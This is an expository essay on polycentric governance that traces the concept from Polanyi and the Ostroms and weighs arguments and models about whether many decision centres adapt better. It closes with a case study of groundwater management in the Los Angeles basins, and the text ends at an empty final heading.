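# Polycentric governance and whether it improves adaptation

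## What polycentric governance means

In polycentric governance, many formally independent bodies hold overlapping authority over the same problem and adjust to one another under rules they all accept. Political scientists first applied the idea to American metropolitan areas in 1961, and researchers have since applied it to water, marine and climate policy. Many of them expect it to cope with change better than a single authority would.

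Lakewood, a city in Los Angeles County, is an example of polycentric governance. The city pays the county sheriff's department to provide its police. It has other contracts with the county for street maintenance and building inspection, according to the City of Lakewood's *The Lakewood Plan*, while special districts, which are local governments set up for one purpose, provide fire protection and libraries. The City of Lakewood's *City government organization and services* also lists a municipal water system. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department (2019) reported that 42 of the county's 88 cities contracted with it for policing. A household in one of these cities pays several governments, and no single local body directs them all.

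### The 1961 definition

Many reformers of the 1950s thought metropolitan areas had "too many governments and not enough government", with overlapping services. They wanted to merge the local governments into one large metropolitan authority, which critics nicknamed Gargantua. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961), the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout objected that nobody had yet studied how the separate governments behaved. They proposed treating the metropolis as a "polycentric political system".

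They used "polycentric" to mean "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". They called it "an empirical question in particular cases" whether the centres also act independently or depend on one another closely enough to form a system. The evidence for a system would be centres that take each other into account as competitors, sign contracts and run joint ventures, or take disputes to a common mechanism such as a court. The centres form a system to the extent that these dealings make their conduct coherent and predictable.

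The definition therefore has a legal part, which an observer can check by reading charters and statutes, and a behavioural part, which requires fieldwork. Counting governments settles only the legal part. Cook County, which includes Chicago, has nearly 500 local governments that each receive property taxes (Civic Federation, 2025). That figure establishes that authority is dispersed, but not whether the park districts, townships and library boards take any account of one another. They do have one connection, because the county treasurer collects the tax for all of them and distributes it.

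Ostrom and colleagues argued that having many governments makes sense because public services differ in scale. For example, a playground matters to a neighbourhood, while national defence matters to a whole country. A government's boundaries need to take in the problem it is meant to control. Pasadena, which suffered badly from smog, could not clean air that drifted in from the rest of southern California. But if a government large enough to control smog also ran the playgrounds, three million people would have a say over each one. The right size also depends on efficient production, fair representation and local self-determination, which often conflict.

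Part of their solution was to separate providing a service from producing it. A city provides policing by deciding how much it wants and paying for it, but another organization can produce it. The body that decides can therefore be smaller than the one that does the work. Los Angeles County, for example, set a price for one police car on continuous patrol, including its supporting services, so that a small city could buy policing by the unit from a large producer.

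Ostrom and colleagues wrote that it was impossible to judge in advance whether a polycentric system or a single jurisdiction would be better. They acknowledged that harm that crosses boundaries is a hard case. A city that forces its factories to cut pollution puts them at a disadvantage against factories in neighbouring cities, so each city uses its neighbours' inaction to excuse its own. Such cases need some way of settling the conflict and, if necessary, sanctions. In a footnote, they added that cooperation and competition among governments can both do damage and may "require some form of central decision-making". Later enthusiasts have sometimes misread the article as a case against central authority as such.

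### From Polanyi to the Nobel lecture

The word "polycentric" came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951* (Jacobs) traces the idea to a 1941 essay in which Polanyi answered a British movement that wanted society to direct scientific research toward practical needs. Polanyi distinguished planned order, in which an authority assigns each member a position, as with soldiers on parade, from what he then called dynamic order and later spontaneous order, in which members move freely and adjust to one another. Judges adjust mainly by consulting earlier judges' decisions, firms by competing, and scientists by doing both, choosing their next problem in light of what others have just published. He thought planning usually handles small groups more efficiently but fails with large ones.

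By the time of *The Logic of Liberty* (1951), Polanyi had a mathematical analogy for this idea. Some problems have many centres, each of which depends on all the others, and nobody can calculate the exact answer in one go. A passage reproduced in Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020) describes approximating the answer by adjusting one centre while treating the others as fixed, then moving to the next. Polanyi considered this method a perfect model of coordination by independent mutual adjustment. In society, however, the centres have interests of their own and may not be trying to solve the same problem.

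A decade after the metropolitan article, Vincent Ostrom returned to Polanyi in *Polycentricity* (Ostrom, 1972) and conceded that he and his co-authors had "seriously neglected" the general system of rules within which Polanyi's independent actors adjust. Warlords who divide a country among themselves do not qualify as polycentric under this requirement, because they accept no common law, even though they are many, independent and intensely aware of one another. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) likewise excludes any anarchy in which the parties share no accepted rules.

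Ostrom contrasted polycentric systems, in which no office has the final monopoly on making, enforcing and changing the law, with monocentric systems, in which a single office or decision structure does. He expected real governments to mix the two. A mostly monocentric state can contain polycentric parts, and vice versa.

Early tests followed in the 1970s, when Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist and Vincent's wife, and her colleagues compared small and large police departments in Indianapolis, Chicago, St. Louis and elsewhere. Aligica and Tarko report that mixtures of small, medium and large departments generally outperformed cities with only one or two large departments. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, adds that residents under the more polycentric arrangements were more satisfied with their safety and with relations between police and community. These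 studies measured the quality of a service but did not establish how well the departments adapted when circumstances changed.

Elinor Ostrom's later and better-known research was about communities that manage a shared resource, such as a fishery or an irrigation system. In McGinnis's summary, she concluded that these communities would probably keep governing themselves only within a wider polycentric system, with several ways to make decisions and resolve conflicts at several levels. The term stayed fairly obscure until the 2000s, but by 2009 it covered far more than city services. That year Ostrom received the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and used the term in the subtitle of her lecture, "Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems" (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023, *Empirical research on polycentric governance*).

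### The attributes in use today

McGinnis finds no single definitive definition even within the Ostroms' own school. There is fair agreement on the ingredients, however. Baldwin and colleagues, adapting an earlier scheme, list six features of structure and process:

- Several decision centres exist. A decision centre is a body that can make and enforce some rules on its own authority, such as a city, an agency, a court or a users' association.
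- Each centre is autonomous, at least within some field. A branch office that only carries out orders does not count.
- Their authority overlaps, so that more than one centre can act on the same river, street or emission.
- Overarching rules bind them all. These are the laws, courts or norms that settle disputes among the centres.
- The centres practise mutual adjustment, which means that they change what they do in response to one another, whether by cooperation, competition, bargaining or litigation.
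- Entry and exit cost little. People can set up a new centre, as the residents of Lakewood did when they incorporated their city in 1954, and they can leave or close an old one.

Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, distinguish overlap from duplication and redundancy. Centres overlap when they share some tasks and differ in others, as a sheriff's department and a federal police agency do. Duplication means that two centres do the same thing in the same way, and redundancy means that one centre can step in if another fails. All three are common in polycentric arrangements, in varying amounts. Whether they help or harm on balance depends on the case and on what the analyst is trying to achieve, though critics tend to treat overlap as waste.

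Scholars disagree mainly about whether the definition should include results. The scheme that Baldwin and colleagues adapt also lists two of these, emergent patterns of behaviour and effective coordination across the whole system. Thiel (2017), in *The Scope of Polycentric Governance Analysis and Resulting Challenges*, quotes an influential definition by the water governance researchers Pahl-Wostl and Knieper, who say that polycentric regimes combine dispersed power "with effective coordination". Thiel notes that including coordination makes the concept easier to measure, but that many would reject it as a defining feature.

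The word "effective" is risky in a definition of polycentric governance. If a system must coordinate well to count as polycentric, every failure is excluded, and the claim that polycentric systems perform well becomes true by definition. A safer definition requires only that the centres take account of one another under shared rules. Two cities that sue each other over a river meet this requirement, even if the judgment harms the river.

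With coordination in this modest sense, two questions are enough to distinguish polycentric governance from its main alternatives.

| Regime | Is authority dispersed? | Is it coordinated? | What it might look like in a metropolitan area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric | Yes | Yes, by mutual adjustment under overarching rules | Cities buy services from the county and take disputes over water to a state court |
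| Fragmented | Yes | Little or not at all | Each city tolerates factory smoke because its neighbours do |
| Centralised | No | Yes, by instruction from one decision centre | One metropolitan government sets policy and its district offices carry it out |

These types are simplified. Blomquist and Schröder treat the polycentric arrangement and the uncoordinated "mess" as poles of a spectrum, with actual cases in between. A region may be at different points on it for policing and for air quality. Formal centralisation does not guarantee coordination. Ostrom and colleagues expected Gargantua to lose track of its neighbourhoods because messages would have to pass through so many layers of hierarchy.

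### What would count as adaptation

Adaptation is a change in rules or practice that keeps or improves results when conditions or knowledge change. Suppose rainfall in a valley drops by a third, and the local water district rewrites its rules for sharing the river. If farms and fish then do about as well as they did before the drop, the district has adapted.

Adaptive capacity is the ability to make such changes. The district might have had a drought plan, trained hydrologists and the legal power to ration water, all visible before the drought began. Researchers usually infer capacity from such institutions and plans. This is reasonable before a shock, but it is weaker evidence because a district can have an excellent plan and never use it.

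A change in rules or practice can also be maladaptive, meaning that it leaves people or ecosystems worse off or more exposed. This would happen if the district responded to drought by letting farmers drill deeper, and the wells in the next valley ran dry. Whether a change looks maladaptive depends heavily on where the observer draws the boundary. Ostrom and colleagues mention a city that discharges its sewage downstream, where the people affected may have no voice in the decision. An observer who looked only at the city could consider this a success.

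To show that a governance system adapted, and that its structure had something to do with it, a study would have to observe four things:

1. A changed condition, such as a drought, a new pollutant or a scientific finding. Without one, a new rule may be ordinary politics.
2. A changed rule or practice that responds to it. Otherwise good results may only mean that the rain came back.
3. A better result than the old rule would have given. In worsening conditions, holding steady can qualify.
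4. A comparison with what a different structure would have done in the same circumstances.

Ostrom and colleagues' account of smog in Southern California is typical in showing that conditions changed and that the rules changed in response. No city could control the air, so counties set up air pollution control districts, and when the counties also proved too small, the state took on a growing role. The article doesn't give measurements of the air before and after, or estimate what a single regional government would have achieved from the start. The response also shifted power upward, so a polycentric system may adapt by becoming less polycentric.

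Results of this kind take years to appear, and Baldwin and colleagues found that most empirical studies of polycentric governance cover two years or less. Comparing a polycentric system with an alternative is harder still. Vincent Ostrom argued in 1972 that evaluating such a system means predicting its performance "as against some other structure", and he suggested treating reforms as political experiments, with the rival predictions set out beforehand. Another approach is to compare neighbouring areas that differ mainly in how they are governed. The Indianapolis police study matched areas served by small independent departments with very similar adjacent areas served by the city force. Such close matches are rare for rivers and reefs, and a region with many governments may also be richer, wetter or more democratic than a region with one, any of which could explain how it fared.

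## Why many decision centres might adapt better or worse

Advocates of polycentric governance give four main reasons to expect it to adapt well. Local bodies can fit their rules to local conditions. Several bodies can try different rules at the same time and copy those that work. Overseers with overlapping duties can catch one another's errors. And if one body makes a disastrous choice, the others may escape the damage. But having many decision centres does not guarantee the conditions that all four benefits depend on, and each extra centre can make agreement slower and blame harder to assign.

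Carlisle (2018), in *Governing Complexity*, drew a list of such conditions from earlier research, mostly on shared natural resources. The model he developed with Rebecca Gruby starts from many overlapping decision centres that take account of one another and adds seven "enabling conditions". The table shows which advantages each condition most directly supports.

| Enabling condition | Adaptation | Local fit | Insurance against failure |
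|---|---|---|---|
| Centres use diverse rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centres exist at different levels and across political boundaries | | Yes | Yes |
| Some centre's authority covers the whole area of the problem | | Yes | |
| General rules and norms apply to everyone in the system | Yes | | |
| Centres have forums or other links through which they deliberate and learn | Yes | Yes | |
| The public can hold decision-makers to account | Yes | | |
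| Parties have several formal and informal ways to resolve conflicts | Yes | | |

The model combines other people's arguments, and Carlisle says it is not yet clear from the literature which conditions are necessary and which are only helpful. Only diversity of rules supports all three advantages. Researchers often assume that having many centres produces diverse rules, but Carlisle points out that independent centres can all choose the same policy.

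### Local fit

One argument for having many decision centres is that local ones have the information to fit rules to their own conditions. A fishing village may notice that the catch has changed before the ministry does, and it knows which restrictions its members will tolerate, so it can write a suitable rule sooner. McGinnis (2011), in *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance*, also expects rules that a community made for itself to have more legitimacy, which should make them easier to enforce.

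Villages cannot manage everything alone, because natural systems are only partly separable. Two neighbouring bays may have their own shellfish beds but exchange water with every tide. Carlisle argues that good fit requires a body for each part to write the local rules, and a body with authority over the whole to deal with whatever crosses between the parts. Without that wider body, local knowledge is not enough, as with Pasadena's smog.

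Boundaries that fit today may stop fitting when a fish stock moves or a city grows. To keep its fit, a system must let people create new bodies or arrange for old ones to work together. It must also give these bodies real autonomy. A central government can hand duties to a local body and still steer it through grants and reporting requirements. Carlisle says it is an open question how much autonomy local bodies need. He studied fishing on Palau's Northern Reef and concluded that gaps in the enabling conditions partly explained why governance there fell short of the expected advantages.

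### Parallel experiments and copying

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Lawyers have since used the idea to defend state control over matters as different as medical marijuana and jury procedure (Cai and Treisman 2007, *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*).

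Suppose five water districts each try a different way of reducing demand, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 67%, compared with 20% if a government imposed one of these policies everywhere.

However, the average number of districts with a working policy is one in both cases, whether five districts each try a separate policy with a one-in-five chance of success or all adopt a single policy with the same chance. The parallel trials raise the average only if districts whose policies failed recognise a success elsewhere and copy it. If they always do, and the copied policy always works, the average rises to about 3.4 districts. If a copied policy works only half the time, the average is about 2.2.

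Copying a policy from elsewhere is difficult because somebody has to measure its results and the lesson has to apply in the new place. Craig Volden, a political scientist, found in 2006 that successful policies in the United States spread between states that resemble each other, which limits their reach. Volden and two colleagues later showed that copying is also difficult to detect, because two governments with the same problem may choose the same policy independently.

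Cai and Treisman question a further assumption, that a central government cannot vary its policies by region. If it can, it could run the five water trials itself, so the fair comparison is with a central government that runs pilots. China has combined local experimentation with central political control, but VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy* suggests that this combination is fragile. Before 2013, a standard deviation more local innovation raised an official's promotion prospects by about 8%. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials gained by complying quickly and thoroughly with central orders instead. A city with its own legal authority can keep experimenting when the central government stops encouraging it, though it may still have little reason to. Wiseman and Owen, in *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, cite risk aversion and free-riding as reasons why American states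 experiment less than the laboratory metaphor implies. They propose judging experiments by their rigour as well as by the level of government that runs them.

Copying can also happen too quickly. In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman published a computer simulation in which 100 agents searched for solutions to a complex problem. Changing one element of a solution altered the value of others, so an agent could reach a solution that no small change would improve, even though much better ones existed. In each round, an agent copied the best solution among the agents it was connected to if that was better than its own, and otherwise tried a small change. Densely connected networks improved fastest at first because all agents soon adopted the best solution then known, but this left them little variety to work with. Sparsely connected networks improved more slowly but ended with better solutions.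 Fast copying did not lead to worse final solutions on simple problems, where small improvements always lead to the best answer.

This result puts two of Carlisle's conditions in tension, because the forums that help centres learn from one another may also make their rules more alike. It is unclear how strong this tension is among real officials. When Winter Mason and Duncan Watts gave a complex search problem to groups of 16 people in 2012, the groups in which information spread faster did better. People do not follow the simulation's copying rule, and some keep exploring even when a good answer is available. Copying is probably most dangerous when a policy looks good early but its faults take years to appear, because by then most of the alternatives may be gone.

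### Free-riding and centralising later

The government that runs a policy experiment bears the cost, but every government that can copy it benefits if it succeeds. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, argued that local governments will ignore the value of their lessons to others, while a central government should take it into account. In his model, centralisation produces more innovation when local governments are relatively similar or numerous.

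*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad 2013; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2015) develops the idea in a model of two districts. Each district chooses a type of policy, such as a more or less market-based health reform, then decides whether to run an experiment at cost *k*. The experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and success adds 1 to the value of the policy. After seeing both results, each district adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's. A policy is worth less to a district the further it is from what that district prefers.

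In one of their numerical examples, an experiment succeeds with probability *p* = 1/3 and has a cost of *k* = 1/4. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.33 exceeds the cost of 0.25. If a neighbour with the same policy is already experimenting, the district's own trial matters only if it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The probability of that is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.22, so the expected gain is now less than the cost, and the district waits and hopes to copy. Only one experiment takes place, although a second would be worthwhile for the two districts together, with a combined expected gain of 0.44.

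Free-riding also affects which policies the districts try. Callander and Harstad found that, for certain levels of difference between the districts, each picks a policy its neighbour will dislike, because a neighbour with nothing attractive to copy has more reason to run its own experiment. Both would be better off if they could agree to stop doing this and instead move their experiments somewhat toward each other's preferences, so that a success would be useful to both. The findings also imply that moderately different districts can do better than very similar ones, which are the most tempted to wait for each other.

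Callander and Harstad propose gradual centralisation, which they call "progressive federalism", as a remedy. The districts experiment first, and a central government later imposes one of the resulting policies on both. Because each district may have to adopt its neighbour's policy, it has more reason to make its own experiment succeed, and often to choose a policy close enough to the middle to be selected. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) illustrates the idea with American health reform, in which the federal government eventually adopted elements of a system that Massachusetts had already enacted. That sequence fits the model, but it does not show that Massachusetts acted to influence national law. Callander and Harstad also cite William Riker's 1964 survey of federations, in which those that centralised over time outperformed those that decentralised. However, success may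 have helped central governments gain power, rather than centralisation causing the success.

The case for gradual centralisation is narrow even within the model. In the basic version, it can beat decentralisation only when an experiment is more likely to fail than succeed and the districts do not differ too much. When Callander and Harstad added more districts, they found that decentralisation was always better once the number of districts reached 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance that an experiment succeeds. If that chance is 20%, the threshold is five districts. A large benefit from having the same policy everywhere would favour centralisation. But if imitators pay innovators the right amount, decentralisation can reach the best possible outcome, which imposed uniformity never can.

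Strumpf thus reaches the opposite conclusion about large numbers of governments from Callander and Harstad, because their models assume different central governments. Strumpf's central government considers the value of shared lessons when deciding how much to experiment, while Callander and Harstad's can only impose uniformity afterwards. Which model is more relevant depends on what the central government in question can do.

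### Overlapping overseers

Overlapping oversight catches errors best when the overseers' mistakes are independent. Suppose three agencies inspect the same dam, and each misses a given defect 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if a shared problem, such as faulty data, makes all three miss the defect one time in five, the chance that they all miss it rises to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.027), or about 22%.

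This is correlated failure, in which several decision centres fail together from a shared cause. The cause might also be a common funder, or a law that requires every agency to measure the wrong thing. Adding inspectors barely helps, since the figure would still be 20% with ten of them.

Overlap can also make each overseer less careful. Carlisle cites research by the political scientist Evan Lieberman on infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Each had an incentive to leave the work to the others, and citizens could not tell whom to blame. If three dam inspectors become so careless that each misses a defect 70% of the time, all three miss it 34% of the time, which is more often than one careful inspector would.

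An overseer who finds an error must also be able to get it corrected. In the Maine lobster fishery, informal groups of fishers known as harbour gangs control access and make some of the everyday rules, while state law protects the breeding stock. State regulators have their own legal power and have intervened when local failures threatened the fishery. Their work is mostly different from the gangs' work, which limits the temptation to leave it to others.

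### Insurance and weakest links

Elinor Ostrom used a row of inshore fisheries to explain how having many decision centres can protect against disaster. In her example, every new policy has a one-in-ten chance of failing. If one agency regulates the whole coast, its policy fails everywhere one time in ten. If three "genuinely independent" authorities each choose a policy for their own stretch, all three fail together only one time in a thousand.

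Her example leaves out the smaller failures. With three authorities, the chance that at least one fails is 27%, and the average share of the coast that suffers is still a tenth. Dividing authority makes total loss rarer but partial losses more frequent. This is often better, since the surviving fisheries can feed people in the meantime and their rules offer a model for repair. But it works only if the authorities use different policies and the damage stays where it started. If all three regulate the same migrating stock, overfishing under one of them can ruin the catch for all.

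When damage spreads across jurisdictions, having more centres can increase the risk. Suppose ten jurisdictions each have a 2% chance per year of an accident that harms everyone. If the accidents are independent, the yearly chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. This is a weakest-link risk, in which one centre's lapse harms everyone, however careful the others are. To bring the total down to 2%, each jurisdiction would have to cut its own risk about tenfold.

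If a central government took over ten equally dangerous sites and ran them just as well, the total risk would still be 18%. Centralisation reduces the risk only if it closes sites or makes them safer, for instance by enforcing a standard that the most careless jurisdiction would have ignored. Common minimum standards can do this while leaving jurisdictions free to set stricter ones. In McGinnis's account of American environmental policy, some states imposed stricter rules, poorer states offered laxer ones to attract industry, and federal regulation set a minimum for all of them.

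### Coordination, vetoes and blame

Transaction costs are the time, money and effort that go into finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing. They can grow faster than the number of centres, because twenty bodies form 190 possible pairs and forty form 780. Few systems need every pair to negotiate, and a shared forum can replace most of the separate talks. But Carlisle warns that powerful members can dominate forums and skew the information that everyone else receives. Poorer members may not be able to afford to take part. A forum dominated in this way may then reduce the variety of ideas that was supposed to help the system adapt.

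The need for consent can slow adaptation even more. If eight bodies must all approve a change, and each consents independently with 90% probability, the change passes only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). To raise that to 90%, each body would have to consent almost 99% of the time. Most of this difficulty comes from the unanimity rule. If five of the eight votes were enough, the same bodies would approve the change more than 99% of the time. Real bodies also bargain, so a payment or an amendment may win over a reluctant member, though it makes the policy more expensive or weaker.

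In 1988, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a stubborn form of this problem, which he called the joint-decision trap, using German federalism and the European Community as examples. The higher level could act only if member governments agreed unanimously or nearly so, and otherwise the old policy stayed in force. A government that benefited from the old policy could therefore keep it in place after it had stopped serving the group. The voting rule was also hard to change, because that too required the members' agreement.

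Vetoes protect people from bad changes, which is why constitutions contain them. But they also favour the existing rule, even when it has stopped working and adaptation is needed. Polycentric systems are less exposed to vetoes if their members can act separately. For example, a city that can change its own water prices without asking its neighbours does not face the 43% problem.

Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. A voter unhappy with the state of a river may face a city, a water district and a national regulator, each of which can plausibly blame the others. If no one is held responsible for a mistake, there is little reason to correct it. Carlisle also cites researchers who expect more accountability, because they think a narrow interest will find it harder to capture several levels of government than one. Both effects may occur in the same system. Independent monitoring, audits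 and public reporting could help voters, though Carlisle found too little research to recommend a general strategy.

### McGinnis's six failures

McGinnis, who is sympathetic to polycentric governance, argues that real systems tend to fail in six ways. He pairs each with a possible remedy.

| Failure | How it arises | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Structural inequities | Small, concentrated groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones and can push costs onto them | Other channels through which the losing groups can organise |
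| Incremental bias | Many veto points leave room only for small changes | An appeal to authorities at another level |
| High complexity | Taking part demands so much effort that existing experts gain a large advantage | New connections that offer other ways to take part |
| Deep structural fissures | Insiders dominate each policy field, and the fields do not coordinate | New technologies or shocks that change how the fields connect |
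| Coordination failures | Collective action is especially difficult at large scales | Efforts by lower-level actors, or leadership from above |
| Lack of normative clarity | No single goal guides all the actors at all levels | Acceptance that several goals are legitimate |

Incremental bias is a particular problem for adaptation because a small success can prevent a larger one. McGinnis takes an example from Paul Starr's history of American health care. Many early supporters of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, hoped it would expand to cover everyone. But Medicare and its companion programme, Medicaid, cost far more than expected, which created strong opposition to any expansion. People who have coverage that suits them may also resist a wider reform, even one that would eventually benefit them.

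Several of the remedies are weaker than the problems they address. Waiting for a technological shock is not really a plan, and appealing to another level helps only if someone there has the power and the will to act. McGinnis compares the failures to market failures, which economists often try to fix by creating a missing market, and he advises reformers to look for "missing institutions". This advice is useful to reformers, but it makes the theory hard to test, as does putting "effective" in the definition. In both cases, researchers can explain away any failure unless they make their predictions in advance.

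### Predictions for the cases

1. Decision centres whose boundaries contain the problem, and which control their own rules and money, should adapt sooner than a distant authority would. Where the harm crosses their boundaries, little should improve until a wider body or agreement takes it on.
2. Centres should have different rules from one another, and the successful rules should spread. If every centre had the same rule from the start, or nobody copied the better ones, parallel experiment cannot explain an improvement.
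3. Overseers with their own data and the power to act should catch errors that others miss. Those that depend on the same tests, reports or assumptions should tend to fail together.
4. One centre's failure should remain local when the resource is separable. When damage spreads, systems with an enforced common minimum should do better than those without one.
5. Where every centre must consent, change should come late and be small, unless a court, a higher government or a payment breaks the deadlock.
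6. A central government that permits regional pilots and outside scrutiny should gain many of the same benefits. If it does, formal independence matters less than advocates of polycentric governance suppose.

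## Groundwater management around Los Angeles

*Public Entrepreneurship*, Elinor Ostrom's doctoral dissertation (1965), traced how the water users of one coastal basin near Los Angeles spent almost two decades trying to keep seawater out of their wells. In her best-known book, published in 1990, she used the area's basins to argue that people can build new institutions in small steps if the surrounding political system helps them. Her student William Blomquist compared eight basins in the region in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California* (1992) and credited their success to polycentric self-government.

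### Why the wells turned salty

A groundwater basin is a body of sand and gravel that holds water in its pores. Rain and rivers refill it, and wells draw it down. Its safe yield is roughly the amount that pumpers can take each year without depleting it over the long run. If they take more, the water level falls and pumping costs rise. Near the coast, the pressure of the fresh water normally keeps the ocean out, but salt water moves in once the water level drops below sea level.

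West Basin lies under coastal cities such as El Segundo and Redondo Beach. Much of its fresh water flows underground from Central Basin, its inland neighbour, which depends on the San Gabriel Valley further up. By the 1930s, pumping in West Basin regularly exceeded the fresh supply. It reached 75,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons) in 1945 and more than 90,000 in 1952, compared with the safe yield of 30,000 that state engineers recommended. In the mid-1940s, salty irrigation water killed the grass in parks and school grounds.

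No pumper could stop this alone, and California law encouraged each one to make it worse, because a pumper could strengthen its legal claim by taking more water. Oil companies, cities and water companies therefore competed to pump more and kept the data from their own wells private. Nobody knew the total pumped from the basin until the 1950s.

### Raymond Basin's method and the West Basin bargain

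The first solution came from Raymond Basin, around Pasadena. Pasadena sued the other pumpers in 1937. Under the older legal rules, a trial might have given some a full supply and others nothing. Most preferred to negotiate, using facts that state engineers had gathered for the court. The 1945 judgment gave all claims equal priority and reduced them until the total matched the safe yield, an approach lawyers call mutual prescription. Holders could also sell their rights.

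That same year, West Basin's main pumpers formed an association, and two water companies and the city of Torrance filed a suit modelled on Pasadena's. Kenneth Wright, a lawyer who had helped negotiate the Raymond settlement, gave the pumpers copies of its judgment. They adopted this legal method before anyone could know whether the courts would uphold it. An appeals court overturned the Raymond judgment in 1947, and the California Supreme Court restored it only in 1949.

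The state engineers took until 1952 to report on West Basin, at a cost of $171,536. They recommended cutting pumping by two-thirds. Imported water cost about twice as much as groundwater, so Ostrom estimated that the cut would add at least $600,000 a year to the cost of supplying the basin. Most large pumpers refused. The association then appointed a committee of lawyers and engineers, which looked for a total between 90,000 acre-feet, which most pumpers thought too high, and 30,000, which they thought too low. The committee based each pumper's share on use before October 1949, which produced a total of about 64,000 acre-feet.

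In 1955, 46 producers began cutting their pumping by a quarter under an interim agreement. An exchange pool, also borrowed from Raymond Basin, let producers who could not easily switch to imported water buy part of another producer's allowance. The final judgment of 1961 kept similar terms and gave 99 parties rights to about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the recommended safe yield.

The city of Hawthorne never signed the interim agreement to limit pumping, so the agreement did not bind it. By 1959-60 it was pumping over 2,250 acre-feet more than the agreement would have allowed. Its neighbours paid for imported water while the falling water level under Hawthorne pulled salt water toward their wells. The court's judgment did bind Hawthorne, which lost its appeal about 18 years after the case began. The theory predicts this kind of delay when every centre must consent.

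In 1965, Ostrom judged the case more harshly than its later reputation would suggest. She repeated a common estimate that the litigation had cost $5 million and called this "a high price for the actual progress made". Between 1955 and 1961, the area with salty groundwater grew by about 1,300 acres, to 8,000. The settlement slowed the damage but left pumping above the natural supply.

### Imports, a barrier and a new district

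Since the pumpers would not cut to the safe yield, they needed more water. In 1947, voters in the areas with the worst salt problem created a municipal water district to buy Colorado River water from the Metropolitan Water District, the regional wholesaler. An earlier attempt to include the whole basin had failed because inland communities did not want to pay for a problem on the coast, but those communities asked to join within two years of the district's creation.

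The pumpers also wanted a barrier against seawater. Engineers proposed injecting fresh water into a line of wells along the coast to raise an underground ridge of water that would block the sea. The Los Angeles County Flood Control District tested this in an abandoned well at Manhattan Beach. It also tried letting water soak down from ponds, but too little reached the main aquifers to form an effective barrier. The state then paid $750,000 for a one-mile trial of the wells, and the trial had succeeded by the end of 1953. Most of the injected water flowed inland and helped refill the basin.

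A full barrier would stretch eleven miles and cost an estimated $5 million to build, plus $500,000 a year to run, not including the water. If West Basin paid for all of it, Central Basin would get protection for free. Central Basin's heavy pumping was also reducing the flow into West Basin. West Basin's boundary therefore covered too small an area for the problem, as Pasadena's had for smog.

Water officials from across the region drafted a state law, passed in 1955, that let areas create replenishment districts. The one for Central and West Basins began in 1959. It charges for each acre-foot pumped and uses the money to buy water, some for the barrier and some for spreading grounds, where it soaks into the earth. A property tax helped pay to build the barrier. The district's board could decide by majority vote, whereas the pumpers' associations had relied on unanimous consent.

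### Central Basin's shortcut and Orange County's tax

Central Basin's pumpers learned from the delays in neighbouring West Basin and negotiated before going to court. The replenishment district hired a private engineer to check their records, which avoided another long state investigation, and ten lawyers with experience of the West Basin case reviewed the draft agreement. The district filed suit in January 1962, naming 700 parties, and an interim agreement took effect nine months later, a stage West Basin had taken more than nine years to reach. Pumping by those who signed fell 21% in the first year, and the court issued its final judgment in 1965.

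Central Basin took a shortcut by copying West Basin's procedure, but it also copied West Basin's main weakness. Planners had hoped to cut pumping by about 70,000 acre-feet, but the agreement cut it by 45,000. Ostrom also found that the district had no intention of asking the court to determine a safe yield, because pumpers in both basins strongly opposed it.

Orange County's water district, created in 1933, went to court against upstream users but never assigned fixed rights to its own pumpers. Blomquist describes how it instead taxed pumping and used the money to replace whatever people took above the safe yield. This spared the county a long fight over shares. Of the basins he compared, Orange County also had the most small pumpers, although they had no rights to sell if they wanted to stop. Its management costs per acre-foot were the highest, and those of Raymond Basin, which had no basin-wide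 replenishment programme to pay for, were the lowest.

| Response | Main decision centres | Overarching rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond Basin limit, 1945 | Pasadena, the other pumpers and the trial court | State water law, as the California Supreme Court interpreted it in 1949 |
| Imports to West Basin, from 1949 | West Basin Municipal Water District and Metropolitan | State laws allowing local voters to create water districts |
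| West Basin limits, 1955 and 1961 | The pumpers' association and the trial court | The court's power to enforce a settlement, including on Hawthorne |
| Barrier trial, 1951-53 | Los Angeles County Flood Control District | State legislation that provided the money |
| Replenishment, from 1959 | The replenishment district | The state act of 1955 |
| Central Basin limits, 1962 and 1965 | The replenishment district, the pumpers' association and the trial court | State water law and the court's power to enforce a settlement |
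| Orange County pump tax | Orange County Water District | The state law that created the district and its later amendments |

The basins clearly copied one another, though mostly in sequence rather than through parallel experiments. Shared staff helped, as the same executive secretary worked for the associations in West Basin, Central Basin and the upper San Gabriel Valley. Orange County adapted the barrier design for its coast but kept its different approach to pumping rights.

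Copying did not always work. A trial judge applied mutual prescription to the basins along the upper Los Angeles River, but the California Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1975. Chino Basin, further east, had to design its 1978 settlement around that ruling. Along the Mojave River, a local water agency and a group of upstream pumpers spent ten years on a similar lawsuit, which failed and left lasting hostility. Blomquist blamed most of the region's failures on attempts to impose a formula, or to act before users agreed they had a problem.

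### The basins in 2025 and 2026

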